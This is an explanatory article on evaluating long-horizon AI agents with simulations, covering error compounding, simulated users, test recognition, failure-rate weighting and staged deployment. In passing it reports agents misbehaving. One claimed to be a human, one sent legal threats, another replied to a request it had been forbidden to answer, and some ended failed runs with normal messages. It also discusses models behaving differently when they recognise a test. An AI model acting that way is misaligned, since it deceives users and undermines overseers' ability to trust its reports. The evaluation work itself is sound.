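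To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still affected them. Those errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Whether errors compound in this way therefore depends on the model and how it is used, so evaluators can't assume that it happens in every agent.

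Khanal and colleagues argue that success rates fall faster with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. They assume that a task of 30 minutes to 2 hours is about four times as long as one of up to 5 minutes. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so a constant failure rate predicts 33% success on the longer ones (0.758⁴), but its actual rate was 22%.

In the same data, DeepSeek V3 shows the opposite result. By the same calculation, it should have fallen from 92.9% to 74%, but it scored 84.8%. The conclusion also depends on the assumed ratio of task lengths. If the longer tasks were six times as long, the prediction for Qwen3 30B would be 19%, slightly below its actual score.

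In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) controlled length more directly by adding subtasks to tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. With GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, success rates stayed steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. A constant chance of failure per subtask would give a smoother decline, with the largest drop at the start. But the added subtasks may have been harder than the original ones, which could also explain the sharp drop.

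Some tasks combine several independent jobs, so an agent's success rate on the whole task can be compared with its success rates on the separate jobs. If an agent succeeds at three jobs 90%, 80% and 70% of the time when it does each alone, it should complete all three in about 50% of combined runs. A much lower rate would mean that combining the jobs causes failures, for instance because the agent forgets an instruction or carries an error from one job into the next.

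*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents recover from errors by tracing the errors in 95 failed runs, mostly of agents working in teams to answer questions. In the larger of its two collections of runs, the typical error occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. None of these responses fully removed the error. Agents often changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief.

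These figures understate how often agents recover, because the study includes only failed runs. Suppose agents make an early error in 100 runs, correct it in 90 and fail in the other 10. A study of the 10 failures would find no corrections, even though agents corrected 90% of the errors. The study does mention agents that repaired one error and then failed because of another. To measure how often errors persist, an evaluator has to follow all runs that contain an early error, including those that succeed.

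A language model labelled where the error started, and its label was within one step of the human label in only 59% of the runs that had both labels. The finding that errors start early is therefore more reliable than the exact step where they start.

Longer tests also have more chances to malfunction. In an early trial by Khanal and colleagues, three models reached their daily usage limits after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. In one collection that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in 26 of 58 runs. In 25 of those 26, the test software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Evaluators should report interrupted runs separately and state the step at which each one stopped.

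### What a simulation lacks

Simulated users may not behave as real ones would. In the tests described earlier, some invented details and others never changed their minds. Vending-Bench's customers were simpler still. Their purchases were calculated with a formula based on the price, the weather and the day of the week, and they couldn't bargain with the agent or mislead it.

In 2025, Anthropic had a modified version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent lost money over time, and employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. More runs of the Vending-Bench simulation could not have revealed how easily customers could talk the agent into a loss. The comparison is limited, though, because AI company employees who enjoy provoking an agent are not typical shoppers.

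The severity of a failure is hard to measure when a simulation leaves out its consequences. An agent that gave up in Vending-Bench lost only $2 a day, so Sonnet's worst result was better than GPT-4o's average. The score did not reflect the attempted report to the FBI or the threats of legal action that Claude 3.5 Haiku sent to a supplier. In 92 of the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, no action touched a shared or outside system. Such runs can reveal reasoning mistakes, but not whether an agent would damage a customer's account.

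A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In Vending-Bench, o3-mini wrote that it would "advance the simulation to the next day", so it evidently had some indication that the business wasn't real. The GAIA file paths mentioned earlier included the benchmark's name. Recognising a test could make an agent more careful because it expects someone to check its work, or less careful because it expects no real harm.

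Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 2% when it doesn't. Even a million runs of a test it recognises would measure only the 0.1% rate and miss the 2% rate. An evaluator can check for this problem by comparing otherwise identical tasks with and without obvious clues that they are tests, such as tool names that mention a simulation. A difference would suggest that recognition matters. Equal results are less informative, because the model may have recognised both versions, or neither.

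Narrow scenarios cause a different error, which an evaluator can partly correct by weighting each type of request by its share of real use:

expected failure rate = sum over request types of (share of real use × failure rate in the test)

Suppose an airline's agent fails on 1% of routine requests and 10% of disputes. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 5.5%. If disputes make up only 5% of real requests, weighting the results to match gives an expected rate of 1.45%. Weighting can't correct for a type of request that the test leaves out.

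### The case for simulation

A simulation can repeat the same situation, which a real shop can't. Backlund and Petersson changed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini and found that removing it didn't increase sales. Without that cost, the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. To learn this from real shops, they would have needed several similar ones and a way to separate the fee's effect from differences in location and customers.

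Simulations also let evaluators introduce faults deliberately. Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into a model's history and showed that the errors themselves caused more errors. This would be difficult to show from records of ordinary use, because a hard task might cause both the early and later errors. A simulated attack or deletion also harms no one, so evaluators can study behaviour that they could never allow in a live system.

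Simulated runs can be very cheap. An early trial by Khanal and colleagues cost $4.26 for 1,322 runs, or about a third of a cent each. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had installed seven real vending machines run by agents by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025*. Those machines can show how agents deal with real customers and suppliers, but seven is too few to estimate how often rare failures occur across locations.

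### Checking a simulation against real use

The most useful evidence would compare the same agent's failure rates on the same kinds of task in simulation and in real use. Such published comparisons are hard to find, even in 2026. The real vending machines could provide one, but the evaluator would have to count the same types of failure in both settings, not just compare final bank balances.

A recorded failure rate depends on how failures are detected as well as how often they happen. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of runs both in simulation and in real use. A program finds every failure in the simulation, but customers report only a fifth of the real ones. The recorded rate in real use will be 1%, and the simulation will look five times too pessimistic. This could easily happen, since most failed runs in the Thinkingbox tests ended with a normal closing message. A fair comparison needs the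 simulation's checks applied to a random sample of real runs, whether or not anyone complained.

The test should include tasks of several lengths, up to the longest the operator plans to allow. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can run a few very long tasks to see whether new kinds of failure appear, and use shorter ones to estimate rates. Recording when the first serious error occurs in each run shows whether risk is still rising when the test ends. If risk is still rising, the results are a poor guide to how the agent will perform on longer tasks.

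An operator can then deploy the agent in stages. At first, the agent proposes actions and a person carries them out, so the operator can see how it handles real requests without letting it do damage. This stage can't show how the agent reacts to the results of its own mistakes, because the person will often prevent those mistakes. In the next stage, the agent handles a small share of requests and has only permissions that are easy to reverse. By the rule of three, 300 independent runs without a serious failure would put the upper bound on the rate of serious failures at about 1%, so moving on after 20 good runs would mean accepting a much larger risk.

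Incident records can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. Wang, Bai and colleagues matched incidents involving OpenClaw, an email-based agent system, to the types of failure in their benchmark. In one incident, agents kept saving large attachments until the mail server failed. Each save was harmless on its own, so a short test would probably have missed the problem. In another, after hundreds of turns, an agent replied to an outside request, which its initial instructions had forbidden.

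Matching benchmark failures to reported incidents shows that such failures also occur outside the benchmark, but it gives no rates, because a list of incidents doesn't include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Operators should therefore record the total number of runs as well as the incidents, along with the agent's version, its permissions and how long each failed run had lasted when the trouble began. They can then reproduce an incident in simulation, fix the cause and test the new version many times before giving it access to the live system.
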